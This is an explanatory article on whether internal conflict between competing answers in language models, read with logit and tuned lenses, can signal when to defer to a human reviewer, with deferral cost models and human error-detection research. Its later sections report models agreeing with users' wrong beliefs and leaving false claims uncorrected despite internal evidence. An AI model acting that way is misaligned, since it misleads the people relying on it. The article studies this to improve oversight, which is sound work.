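# Internal conflict between competing answers as a signal for deferring to humans

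## What it means for a model to hold competing answers

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it produces one answer, piece by piece, but its internal computation can support several answers that cannot all be true. Each of these is a *candidate answer*, and "I don't know" counts as one. *Internal conflict* means measurable support inside the model, on a single input, for two or more candidate answers.

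Since about 2020, researchers have had simple tools for measuring the support for each competing answer in a model's intermediate calculations. If conflict between answers is associated with mistakes, a system could measure it and hand the doubtful cases to a human. This would be worthwhile only if the measurement provides information beyond the confidence a user can already see in the output.

### How a transformer builds an answer

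Nearly all current language models are transformers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains how they work for people outside the field. A transformer first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words (Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four). It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then refines the vector at every position. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately and often supplies stored facts.

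Layers add to the vector and never replace it. If hₗ is the vector after layer l, and Fₗ is what that layer computes, then

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Researchers call this running vector the *residual stream*. Its last state equals the starting vector plus everything that every head and MLP has added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). So one head can add something that favours Paris while another adds something that favours London, and the sum includes both contributions.

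An output step turns the last state into probabilities. It rescales the state vector to a standard size (normalisation) and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a raw score, or *logit*. Softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again.

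### Reading and changing the intermediate states

Nothing prevents a researcher from applying the output step early. That is the *logit lens*:

logits at layer l = W · norm(hₗ)

After softmax, these are the probabilities the model would give if it stopped at layer l. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, after noticing that the middle layers of GPT-2 gave readable results. Very early layers often produced nonsense, later ones produced words of roughly the right type, and somewhere in the middle a fairly good guess appeared that the remaining layers refined. The post suggests that the method works because each layer only adds to the vector it receives and training discourages large weights, so the vectors tend to stay in one coordinate system from layer to layer. At the last layer the formula reproduces the model's output exactly, which *Semantic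 Gravity Wells* (2026) checked for every prompt it used. For an answer of several tokens, that paper reads only the first, so two candidates that begin with the same token would look identical.

Coordinates do drift between layers in many models, though. The *tuned lens* of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, adds a small correction for each layer, a matrix Aₗ and an offset bₗ:

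tuned logits at layer l = W · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Training leaves the model unchanged and fits only A and b, so that the reading at each layer comes as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. Because the target is the model's output and not the correct answer, training does not push the correction to learn facts that the model lacks. Both lenses have biases, and decoding information with either one does not show that later layers use it.

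A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activations. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model relies on it. *Ablation* tests reliance by switching off a component, often by setting its output to zero, and recording what changes. *Activation steering* adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards a chosen behaviour, such as refusing a request.

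### Four things called conflict

In the literature, "conflict" refers to at least four different things. They often occur together, but a measure of one need not correlate with the others.

Layers can favour different answers at different depths. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked Llama-3.2-3B, a small 28-layer model, to count ten repetitions of the word "apple". Through the logit lens, the leading number is "14" after layers 22 and 23, then the correct "10" after layers 24 and 25. The MLP in layer 26 then restores "14", which the model outputs. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, report a similar pattern when models count the letters in a word, with late components lowering the score of the correct count. Their models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing,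 so it is unclear how much of a usable answer there was to suppress. They measure suppression as the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. This works in a laboratory, but a deployed system does not have the correct answer and would have to compare the leading candidates with each other.

Separate components can also push the output toward different answers at the same time. Since the residual stream is a sum, researchers can work out how much each head or MLP contributes to the gap between two logits. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) did this for individual attention heads on prompts containing a false statement. Most of the contributions came from a few specialised heads, some favouring the fact the model had stored and others the false version. A lens can miss this conflict because it reads only the total, and contributions of +3 and −3 leave the same gap as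 no contributions at all.

Papers usually use *knowledge conflict* to mean a conflict between a model's stored knowledge and the text in its prompt. The standard set-up, as *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) describes it, puts a contradicting sentence such as "The capital of France is London" before a factual question. This definition specifies where the competing answers come from, but not where in the model's computation they interact. A 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, which *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) summarises, adds conflicts between passages in the prompt and conflicts within the model's stored knowledge.

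The lens has shown both related kinds of conflict. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) gave models worked examples of a rule, one of them corrupted, and found that the probabilities of the correct and corrupted rules rose together in the late layers. For conflict within memory, *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) compared a version of GPT2-XL trained on contradictory facts with one trained on clean data. The entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely the probability spreads, fell similarly in both models until layer 40. It then kept falling towards 0 in the clean model but rose towards 1 in the other. In this second case, the conflict could be seen in the final probabilities without examining the model's internals.

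The remaining conflict is between answering and abstaining, and it does not require two competing factual answers. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures it with a margin, the highest logit among tokens that would begin an answer minus the highest among tokens that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, the margin in Qwen 3.5 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, was +3.25 even though late components pushed towards abstaining.

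### Conflict and ignorance

A model can also be uncertain because no candidate has much support. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) illustrates the difference by asking who the head coach is at two football clubs. The head coach of Forest Green Rovers, an obscure English club, may hardly appear in the training data. Chelsea's head coach appears many times under different names, including Thomas Tuchel, Graham Potter and Mauricio Pochettino, each correct at some point. Dey and colleagues propose looking up documents for the Rovers question and spending more reasoning on the Chelsea question. They also propose two probes to tell the cases apart, but their early results use other uncertainty scores.

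A classifier's final probabilities may not distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. Hu and Khan (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, imagine a classifier that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative. If it is well calibrated, it gives 50/50 both for a review that calls a restaurant bad but its food acceptable for the price and for the irrelevant sentence "Deep learning is data hungry". The review has an evidence strength of 50 for each class, while the irrelevant sentence has 1 for each, the value for no evidence. Hu and Khan define *vacuity*, or lack of evidence, as the number of classes divided by total strength, which gives 2/100 = 0.02 for the review and 2/2 = 1 for the irrelevant sentence. Their measure of *dissonance*, or conflicting evidence, is 0.98 for the review and 0 for the irrelevant sentence.

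Their classifier learns to output evidence directly. An ordinary language model outputs logits, and converting them to probabilities with softmax discards their overall level. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities (0.88 and 0.12) as logits of 30 and 28. It proposes treating the size of the raw logits as strength of evidence, which would distinguish "I do not know" from "I know more than one answer". The idea is attractive, but its basis is uncertain because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged. Any link between size and evidence must therefore arise indirectly, from how training proceeds.

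A deferral score that looks for two strong competing answers will miss questions where the model has no basis for any answer, though those questions may need a human just as much. One that measures only how spread out the probabilities are will flag both cases without distinguishing them.

### Confidence and deferral

*Output confidence* is how sure a model appears from its output, measured by either the probability it assigns to its answer or the certainty it states in words. Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches how often the model is right, so about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

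A model can be perfectly calibrated without its confidence showing which answers are wrong, as when it assigns 80% to every answer and is right 80% of the time. *AUROC* measures how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that the score ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The same statistic works for any two groups. Nguyen and colleagues used their margin to separate answerable from unanswerable questions and got an average AUROC of 0.811 across ten models and three datasets.

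When a system is uncertain about an answer, it can decline to answer (*abstention*) or pass the case to a human, who then decides (*escalation* or *deferral*). A *deferral policy* is the rule that uses a signal to choose between answering and deferring. The rule is usually a threshold, which depends on how harmful errors are and how valuable human attention is. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model answers itself. If a policy sends 150 of 1,000 questions to a person, coverage is 85%.

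### One question, layer by layer

A hypothetical 32-layer model is asked, "What is the capital of Turkey?" To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes only three candidate answers. The table gives each candidate's logit-lens reading, with its probability after softmax in brackets.

| After layer | Ankara | Istanbul | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.0 (31%) | 1.2 (38%) | 1.0 (31%) |
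| 18 | 5.0 (81%) | 3.5 (18%) | 1.0 (1%) |
| 24 | 7.0 (45%) | 7.2 (55%) | 2.0 (under 1%) |
| 32 (output) | 9.0 (3%) | 12.5 (97%) | 3.0 (under 1%) |

At layer 8 no answer has much support, which resembles ignorance. Ankara, the correct answer, leads clearly at layer 18. By layer 24 the two cities are almost level and both have high scores, and at the end the model answers "Istanbul" with 97% confidence. Components also push in opposite directions in the last eight layers. Suppose that one MLP adds 4.1 to Istanbul's lead over Ankara and one attention head subtracts 0.8. If we ignore changes in the normalisation, the lead goes from 0.2 to 0.2 + 4.1 − 0.8 = 3.5, and the head's opposing contribution can't be seen separately in the output.

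On another question, the eventual answer might lead from the start and finish with the same three logits. Output confidence would be 97% for both questions, so a policy based only on the output would have to treat them alike. A policy that also used the intermediate layers could let the model answer this second question and send the one about Turkey to a person.

Deferring to a person because of this conflict could also waste their time. If we swap the two cities in the table, the model ends on Ankara at 97% after Istanbul led midway. The amount of conflict is the same, but the answer is right. A wrong guess that later layers correct may be a normal part of the computation.

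Some evidence suggests that a model's internal state holds more information than its visible confidence conveys. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, at the last token before its answer. The activations predicted both the model's stated confidence and a separate calibrated measure of confidence, each well beyond what the other could account for. The paper interprets both measures as lossy readouts of a richer internal state. But the probes were trained to predict confidence, and a richer state need not contain a useful record of competing answers. The evidence has to settle whether, among answers given with the same output confidence, those with more internal conflict are wrong more often.

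## When conflict could add to output confidence

Even if researchers find that conflicted answers are wrong more often than other answers with the same output confidence, a deferral policy benefits only if the difference is large enough to change which answers it defers. The difference required depends on how serious errors are, how much time or money reviews take, and how often the reviewer is right.

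### The reject rule and the fallible reviewer

The basic rule comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a classifier should refuse to classify an input. Let r be the probability that its answer is wrong. If an error costs C and a rejection costs R, then answering costs rC on average and rejecting always costs R. Rejecting is cheaper when

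r > R / C

If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for a rejection, the classifier should reject whenever the chance of error is above 10%. Franc, Průša and Voráček (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, describe the simplest way to apply this rule, which is to plug in estimated probabilities. But the rule is optimal for the true probabilities, so a system with poor estimates can follow it exactly and still reject the wrong inputs.

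A fixed rejection cost suits a system that only abstains. But a human who receives a deferred case may get it wrong. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) call the problem of taking the human's errors into account *learning to defer*. They prove that if the human's expected loss is the same on every case, this reduces to the older problem of learning when to reject. Where that loss varies, a model's uncertainty isn't enough to justify deferral. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting these, it may be better for the model to answer despite its uncertainty.

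When errors are the only cost, the rule is simple. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the system should defer when the model's best answer is no likelier to be right than the expert's. Reviews also take time, and *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) includes this by setting the cost of deferral at β, plus α if the expert errs. Let α be the cost of any error, β the cost of a review and e the reviewer's error rate on cases of this kind. Deferring then costs αe + β on average, against αr for answering, so it pays when

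r > e + β/α

Suppose an error carries a loss of 10, a review carries a loss of 1, and the reviewer errs 5% of the time. Deferring then has an expected loss of 10 × 0.05 + 1 = 1.5, so it is better than answering when the model's answer has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. Training with a suitable reward scheme can also teach the model this threshold.

Mozannar and Sontag also show how to learn their rule from examples of the expert's decisions. The classifier gets an extra output for deferral alongside its ordinary classes. On each training example, the loss is −log p(correct class), plus −log p(defer) if the expert got that example right. At the minimum of this loss, each class's output is proportional to the probability that the class is correct, and the deferral output is proportional to the probability that the expert is right. If the best class is 80% likely to be correct and the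 expert is 95% likely to be right, the two outputs are 0.80/1.95 = 0.41 and 0.95/1.95 = 0.49, so the system defers. Training the classes and the deferral output together also lets a model of limited capacity concentrate on the cases that the expert handles badly, which a model trained alone, with a threshold added afterwards, cannot do.

### What a useful conflict score would save

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with a calibrated confidence of 80%, and the costs stay the same. About 200 of the answers are wrong, and a policy based on output confidence has to treat all 1,000 alike. Now suppose a conflict score picks out 300 answers, half of which are wrong, leaving 50 errors among the other 700.

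| Policy | Cost of deferred cases | Cost of the model's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Defer all 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Defer the 300 conflicted answers | 450 | 500 | 950 |
| Defer 300 answers at random | 450 | 1,400 | 1,850 |

Without the score, the lowest possible total is 1,500, reached by sending every question to the reviewer. With the score, the model answers 70% of the questions itself and the total falls by more than a third. In the last row, conflict is unrelated to errors, so the 300 deferred answers contain only 60 of the 200 errors. Using the score then gives a higher total than deferring everything.

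A real but weak association can be just as useless. If 75 of the 300 conflicted answers (25%) and 125 of the other 700 (18%) are wrong, both error rates exceed the 15% threshold, so the reviewer should still see every answer. With 200 errors in total, the score saves money only if more than 95 are among the conflicted answers, leaving fewer than 105 among the rest. That break-even point corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61, while the score in the table has about 0.78. These figures are specific to this example and would change with the costs, but they show why an AUROC a little above 0.5 may have no practical value.

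The example also assumes that the reviewer errs on 5% of conflicted cases, the same rate as on other cases. This is doubtful, since a model may hold competing answers where its sources disagree, and people may find those questions hard too. But with half the conflicted answers wrong, deferring them is still worthwhile until the reviewer's error rate on them reaches 40%.

Conflict could also matter for more confident answers. A thousand answers at 97% confidence, like the "Istanbul" answer in the example of the 32-layer model, contain about 30 errors and cost 300 if nobody reviews them. If a conflict score flags 40 of them, 15 of which are wrong, deferring the 40 costs 60 and the remaining 15 errors cost 150, for a total of 210. The saving is modest, but a policy based on output confidence alone would send none of these errors to a reviewer.

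Statisticians have a name for what output confidence misses in these examples. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study the *grouping loss*, which arises when cases with the same confidence have different true probabilities of being right. It is easiest to see in the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For 1,000 calibrated answers at 80%, the Brier score is 0.16. If the conflicted answers each have a 50% chance of being right and the others 93%, the grouping loss is

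0.3 × (0.50 − 0.80)² + 0.7 × (0.93 − 0.80)² ≈ 0.039

So about a quarter of the total comes from giving unlike cases the same confidence score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in modern vision and language networks, especially on data unlike the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) estimates a lower bound on this loss in large language models by comparing the error rates of subgroups of answers that share a confidence score. Internal conflict would be another way to form the subgroups.

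Ordinary recalibration does not help here because it usually keeps scores in the same order, and answers that shared a score still share one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that such recalibration did little for classifiers that abstain. Only calibrators that also used features of each case meaningfully improved the ranking. A conflict score could serve as such a feature if it carries information that the confidence score lacks.

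### What the output leaves out

Some of that information can disappear in the output step, because softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Evaluations with a fixed set of options often normalise the probabilities over those options alone. With two options, logits of (8, 8) and (1, 1) then both give 50/50.

The full output distribution keeps more information than the two-option confidence. Suppose that 1,000 other tokens in the vocabulary each have a logit of 0. Two candidates with logits of 8 would then receive about 43% each, while two with logits of 1 would receive about 0.3% each. We can therefore tell the two cases apart from the full distribution, without looking inside the model. A conflict score that beats the two-option confidence may only have beaten a poor summary of the output, so a fair test would compute the output-based score from the full distribution.

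Even the full distribution shows little of the late reversal in the 32-layer example, or of contributions that cancel in the residual stream.

The *data-processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory, makes the general point exact. It holds that processing a signal cannot add information about something else. Let H stand for all of a model's internal states on a question, O for its output probabilities and E for whether its top answer is wrong. The model computes O from H, so

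I(E; H) ≥ I(E; O)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The consequence for deferral is easy to prove directly. Any rule that uses the output can also run on the internal states, by first completing the calculation that leads to the output. So the best possible rule based on H costs no more than the best possible rule based on O.

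The two sides of the inequality may be equal, in which case the internal states add nothing. A conflict score also reduces the millions of numbers in H to one, and can easily lose more information about E than the output does. The inequality supports using conflict together with output confidence, because the best rule using both can't be worse than the best rule using confidence alone. It gives no reason to expect conflict alone to outperform confidence.

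A readout must also be able to extract the information. Suppose an answer is wrong exactly when two internal features have opposite signs, and all four combinations of signs are equally common. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted features, gets an AUROC of 0.5 however long it trains, while a probe that multiplies the two features gets 1 from the same states. The inequality also applies one step earlier. With its weights fixed, a model computes H from the prompt, so the prompt must contain at least as much information about the error as H does, but that doesn't make the text of a question a good place to look for the model's mistakes. The practical reason to use internal states is that the model may already have largely converted the question into a form a simple readout can use, and only experiments can show whether it has.

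### Conflict and error detection in people

Psychologists were measuring conflict between competing responses long before language models existed. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, proposed that the brain monitors such conflict to judge when a task needs more control. They linked this function to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the frontal lobe. They defined conflict as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations and measured it in simulated networks with a quantity called Hopfield energy:

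conflict = −Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, and wᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to unit j, which is negative when the two inhibit each other. For two rival responses, conflict grows with the product of their activations, so it is zero if only one is active and largest when both are fully active.

Botvinick and colleagues took their criteria from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who wrote about conflict around 1960. Berlyne wanted a measure that rises with the number of rivals and with their absolute activation, and that peaks when the rivals are equal. He himself chose entropy multiplied by average activation. The table compares the measures for two rivals, with entropy calculated in bits from each rival's share of the total activation.

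| Activations | Entropy | Product | Entropy × average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

Entropy alone cannot separate the first two rows, which resemble logits of (8, 8) and (1, 1). The product separates them clearly, but *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* uses the last two rows to show that the product can give an exact tie and a clear winner the same score, 0.09. Berlyne's measure distinguishes that tie from the clear winner, but only slightly.

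These formulas don't apply directly to logits, which can be negative and have no natural zero. Two candidates at −8 would have a product of 64, the same as two at +8. Multiplying probabilities computed over the full vocabulary avoids this problem. In the example with 1,000 other tokens, the product is about 0.18 for the two strong candidates and less than 0.00001 for the two weak ones.

One simulation by Botvinick and colleagues resembles the situation inside a transformer. A network that recognises four-letter words received either a whole word, such as FISH, or only its first two letters. In both conditions it normally settled on a single word, and the final states were similar. But the letters FI also activated FIND, FINE and FIRE along the way, and conflict stayed much higher than with the full word. An observer who saw only the final state would have missed this difference.

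Conflict can also reveal errors, at least in simulation. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, modelled a task in which people identify the middle letter of a row such as SHS while the outer letters suggest the wrong response. The model sometimes responds too early. It then keeps processing the letters, the correct response becomes active, and both responses are briefly active together. A detector that signalled an error whenever conflict after the response passed a threshold caught 75% of errors, with false alarms on 4.5% of correct trials.

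Those rates make the detector look more reliable than it was, because errors were rare. The model made 90 errors in 1,000 trials, and the detector produced about 68 true alarms and 41 false ones. Only 62% of the alarms marked real errors, so a reviewer who received these cases would find nothing wrong with more than a third of them.

The detector performed much better when Yeung and colleagues started measuring conflict a little later, after it had subsided on correct trials. Under instructions that favoured accuracy, the detector then caught 95% of errors, and fewer than 3% of its signals were false. People in comparable experiments by Patrick Rabbitt noticed 80–95% of their own errors when they had enough time, and 7–9% of the responses they reported as errors were correct. In one of his studies, detection fell from 79% to 56% when the next stimulus appeared only 150 milliseconds after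 a wrong response.

The match in performance does not prove that people detect errors this way, as Yeung and colleagues acknowledge. Their theory sought to explain the error-related negativity, a brain signal that appears just after a mistake, and later evidence for the theory is divided. *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* reviews studies that support a role for conflict and others that complicate it. *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips* offers a rival explanation, in which part of the signal reflects the brain cancelling the wrong movement. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* provides support from a task closer to language, describing simulations of patients with speech impairments naming pictures. How well the patients caught their own errors correlated strongly with the impairments in the conflict-based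 model.

Researchers agree more widely that processing after the decision matters. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, conclude that both confidence and error detection draw on it, although most of the research concerns simple, discrete choices. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* explains why the evidence at the moment of choice is not enough. If people always respond when the evidence reaches a fixed level, that level is the same for right and wrong choices and cannot be used to distinguish them.

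The timing of conflict limits what the human findings imply for language models. In the simulations, conflict on correct trials came mostly before the response, while the conflict that identified errors came after it. Conflict between a transformer's intermediate layers arises before the model produces its token, so it resembles the less informative pre-response conflict. Checking whether a rival answer gains support as the model continues to write would be closer to human error detection.

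### When a threshold helps

Raising the threshold on a confidence score does not always make the remaining answers more accurate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that their accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no *inversion zones*. An inversion zone is a range of scores whose answers are more accurate than all the higher-scoring answers taken together.

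A score that measures the wrong kind of uncertainty can break the condition. Doku tested a system that predicts film ratings, using the number of ratings it had already seen as its confidence score. For new users, dropping the least confident quarter of predictions cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. For predictions about later periods, the error first fell from 1.027 to 1.021 and then climbed to 1.035 as the system dropped more cases, because the number of past ratings does not show whether tastes have changed. Adjusting the thresholds on recent data did not fix this. Disagreement among five separately trained models worked better as a score, lowering the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with one small rise along the way.

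Doku's tests covered recommendations, online shopping and hospital records, not language models, but the theorem applies to any score. However, a score can meet the theorem's condition and still be of little use for deferral. A random score meets it because accuracy stays the same at every threshold, so deferring by that score doesn't improve accuracy. A score can also meet the condition but leave most cases to humans. On 10,000 hospital cases, accuracy rose from 35% to 93% without falling at any point, but at 93% the system handled only 3% of the cases.

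Conflict scores can produce an inversion zone. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and a product measure gives the lowest conflict scores to 100 questions on which no candidate has much support, where the model is right 40% of the time. Another 600 questions have one clear favourite, higher conflict scores and 95% accuracy. The remaining 300 have two strong rivals, the highest conflict scores and 50% accuracy. Overall accuracy is 76%. Deferring the 300 most conflicted questions raises accuracy on the rest to 87%, but a stricter threshold also defers the questions with clear favourites, and accuracy eventually drops to 40%. Even at the better threshold, the model still answers the 100 questions it gets wrong most often. To defer those, the policy would need a second score for how much support the leading answer has.

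## Reading candidate answers layer by layer

Researchers can use a logit lens or a tuned lens to follow competing answers through a model's layers without changing the model. In the Turkish example, the right answer ranked highest midway through but below a wrong one at the end. Some real errors follow this pattern, especially when something in the prompt favours the wrong answer, but many do not.

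### Right answers that late layers override

An early demonstration used few-shot prompts, which contain worked examples of a task followed by a new case. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave such prompts to 11 models for 14 text-classification datasets, including one on the sentiment of financial news. In the main condition, every example was mislabelled according to a fixed rule. For instance, all positive items might be labelled "neutral" and all neutral ones "negative". With 40 of these examples, the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points lower than with correct examples. On tasks with three or more labels, GPT-J chose the label that fitted the false rule about twice as often as it did without examples, so it was following the rule at least some of the time.

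Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to read the answer after each layer. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples up to layer 13 and then diverged, at the same depth on all but two datasets. With false examples, average accuracy was 47.7% after layer 16 but only 37.4% for the full model. With correct examples, stopping at layer 16 lowered accuracy only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%. The gain from stopping early was much smaller in some models. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, gained only 0.9 points, less than the standard error of either accuracy figure.

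If the lens consistently favours one label on a two-label task, these accuracies are unaffected, because an answer counted as correct if the right label scored above its own median for the dataset. Belrose and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on three models for which the logit lens works badly. Accuracy with false examples again peaked at an early layer, at around 40–45%, then fell to chance.

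The value of a change of answer as a deferral signal, though, depends on how often it means an error, which average accuracy doesn't show. GPT-J's accuracy fell by 10.3 points after layer 16. If 10.3% of its answers changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way, flagging every change would produce no false alarms. But the averages would be the same if 30.3% changed from right to wrong and 20% from wrong to right. Then (ignoring changes from one wrong label to another) about 60% of the flagged answers would be wrong, slightly below the model's overall error rate of 62.6%, so the flag would be useless for deciding when to defer.

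Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, produced a much sharper reversal by giving models eight examples that all had the same label. When all eight were labelled "cat", six models of up to 8 billion parameters labelled at most 12% of dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51–86% after a balanced set of examples. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens favoured "dog" on about 100% of these descriptions at layers 9 to 11 and on 0% by layer 14.

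The model appears to have computed the right answer and then discarded it, but the scoring allows another explanation. It covers only descriptions of dogs and counts a reading as correct whenever "dog" scores above "cat". A lens that scored "dog" above "cat" at layers 9 to 11 regardless of the description would also be 100% correct. With balanced examples, the readings at those layers were again about 100% correct, but the output was right only 49% of the time, so a wrong output followed about half the apparently correct readings even without a misleading prompt. Liu argues that any bias in the lens affects both kinds of prompt equally. That supports the finding that the prompts differ in the last layers, but not the claim that the middle layers had identified the animal. Reading the same layers on descriptions of cats would test that claim.

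Output confidence would not reveal these errors. When Liu repeated the test with four possible labels, three models put 83–98% of their probability on the repeated label and less than 5% on the correct one. A lens might flag such cases, but so could a few lines of code that check whether all the examples in a prompt share a label. For this reason, Liu recommends monitoring the variety of labels.

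### Counting letters, comparing decimals and agreeing with users

Late suppression can also appear without a misleading prompt. In a study of letter counting, Datta and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the correct count from the last token of the word. On words absent from their training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time at most layers. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%, so some of the information did not reach that token. The logit lens showed the last two layers moving probability away from the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP moved about 4% of the probability, the last layer's attention heads 9% and its MLP 8%. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the effect (7.5%) came from the last MLP.

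These figures come from about 100 prompts that the models answered incorrectly, and that selection produces some of the effect by itself. At the output, a wrong answer must be more probable than the correct one. If the lens gives every count almost no probability in earlier layers, the gap starts near zero and has to grow, whether or not the correct count was ever more probable. Running the same measurement on correct answers, comparing the correct count with the most probable wrong one, would show how much growth is normal.

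Qwen2.5-3B also answers "1" to nearly every question. Its last layers may add this default regardless of the word, in which case how strongly they favor "1" would not separate right answers from wrong ones. Comparing the output with the probe's count might separate them. But if the probe counts better than the model, a system could use the probe's answer directly instead of calling a human.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) examines a well-known error, the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made this error every time in a "Q: ... A:" format and never in a plainer format ending in "Answer:". Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times but always took the model's most likely token, so the runs amount to little more than one observation per format. Of four other pairs of decimals, only one produced the error in the question-and-answer format.

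The logit lens shows the two formats diverging at layer 25 of 32. In the plain format, "9" becomes the top prediction, with a probability the paper reports as 22.2% in the text and 58.5% in a figure. In the failing format, "9" has only 0.3%, and the top prediction is "both", at 36.5%. The failing run seems to stay undecided for longer, rather than reaching the right answer and then losing it, and a deferral policy might still be able to use that delay. However, 9.8 and 9.11 both begin with "9", so a high probability for that token doesn't show which number the model ranks higher.

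Another source of error is *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with a user who is wrong. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied it in twelve open models and ran the logit lens on three of them, using 200 pairs of prompts per model. In each pair, the user stated a correct belief in one prompt and a wrong one in the other. Pandey sorted the trials by whether the model agreed with the wrong belief or resisted it. At each layer, the lens gave the score of the answer token minus that of its opposite, and the table shows the average gap between the two groups.

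| Model | Largest gap | Layer of largest gap | Gap at output | Excess of largest gap over output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.1 | 19 of 26 | 8.9 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 30 of 32 | 3.5 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.9 | 80 of 80 | 1.9 | 0% |

In the two smaller models, the gap between the groups is widest before the final layer, and Pandey interprets the later narrowing as an override. But the gap does not show that the right answer ever scored higher than the wrong one in the trials where the model gave in. If positive scores favour the right answer, a gap of 20 could come from averages of +15 in the other group and −5 in these trials, which would mean the wrong answer was already ahead on average at that layer.

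In Llama-3.1-70B the gap is largest at the output, even though the model agreed with the user's error in 39% of trials. Pandey suggests that larger models distribute the override across many components, so that no single layer shows it. Three models from three developers are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences. Pandey describes an earlier study by Wang and colleagues that found a late override in seven models, but all had about 7 billion parameters.

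Some induced errors take shape well before the last layers. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) studied task requests containing a false claim, which models may leave uncorrected while they carry out the task. The model's internal representation of the claim was almost identical whether or not it corrected the claim, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 at every layer. The decision to comply formed in the middle layers, and attention to the claim rose only after that. The similarity alone doesn't prove that the model recognised the claim as false, since it could represent a claim the same way without evaluating it. But if the decision does form that early, a search for late reversals would miss these errors.

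### Ordinary wrong answers

These studies all started from a known type of failure. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, instead studied whatever errors five models made on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. They used the tuned lens to track the probability of each answer letter and averaged the results separately for right and wrong answers. The two curves were nearly parallel. In both, the eventual answer jumped ahead at about the same layers and stayed ahead, though its probability afterwards was lower when it was wrong. That difference remains at the last layer, where output confidence captures it.

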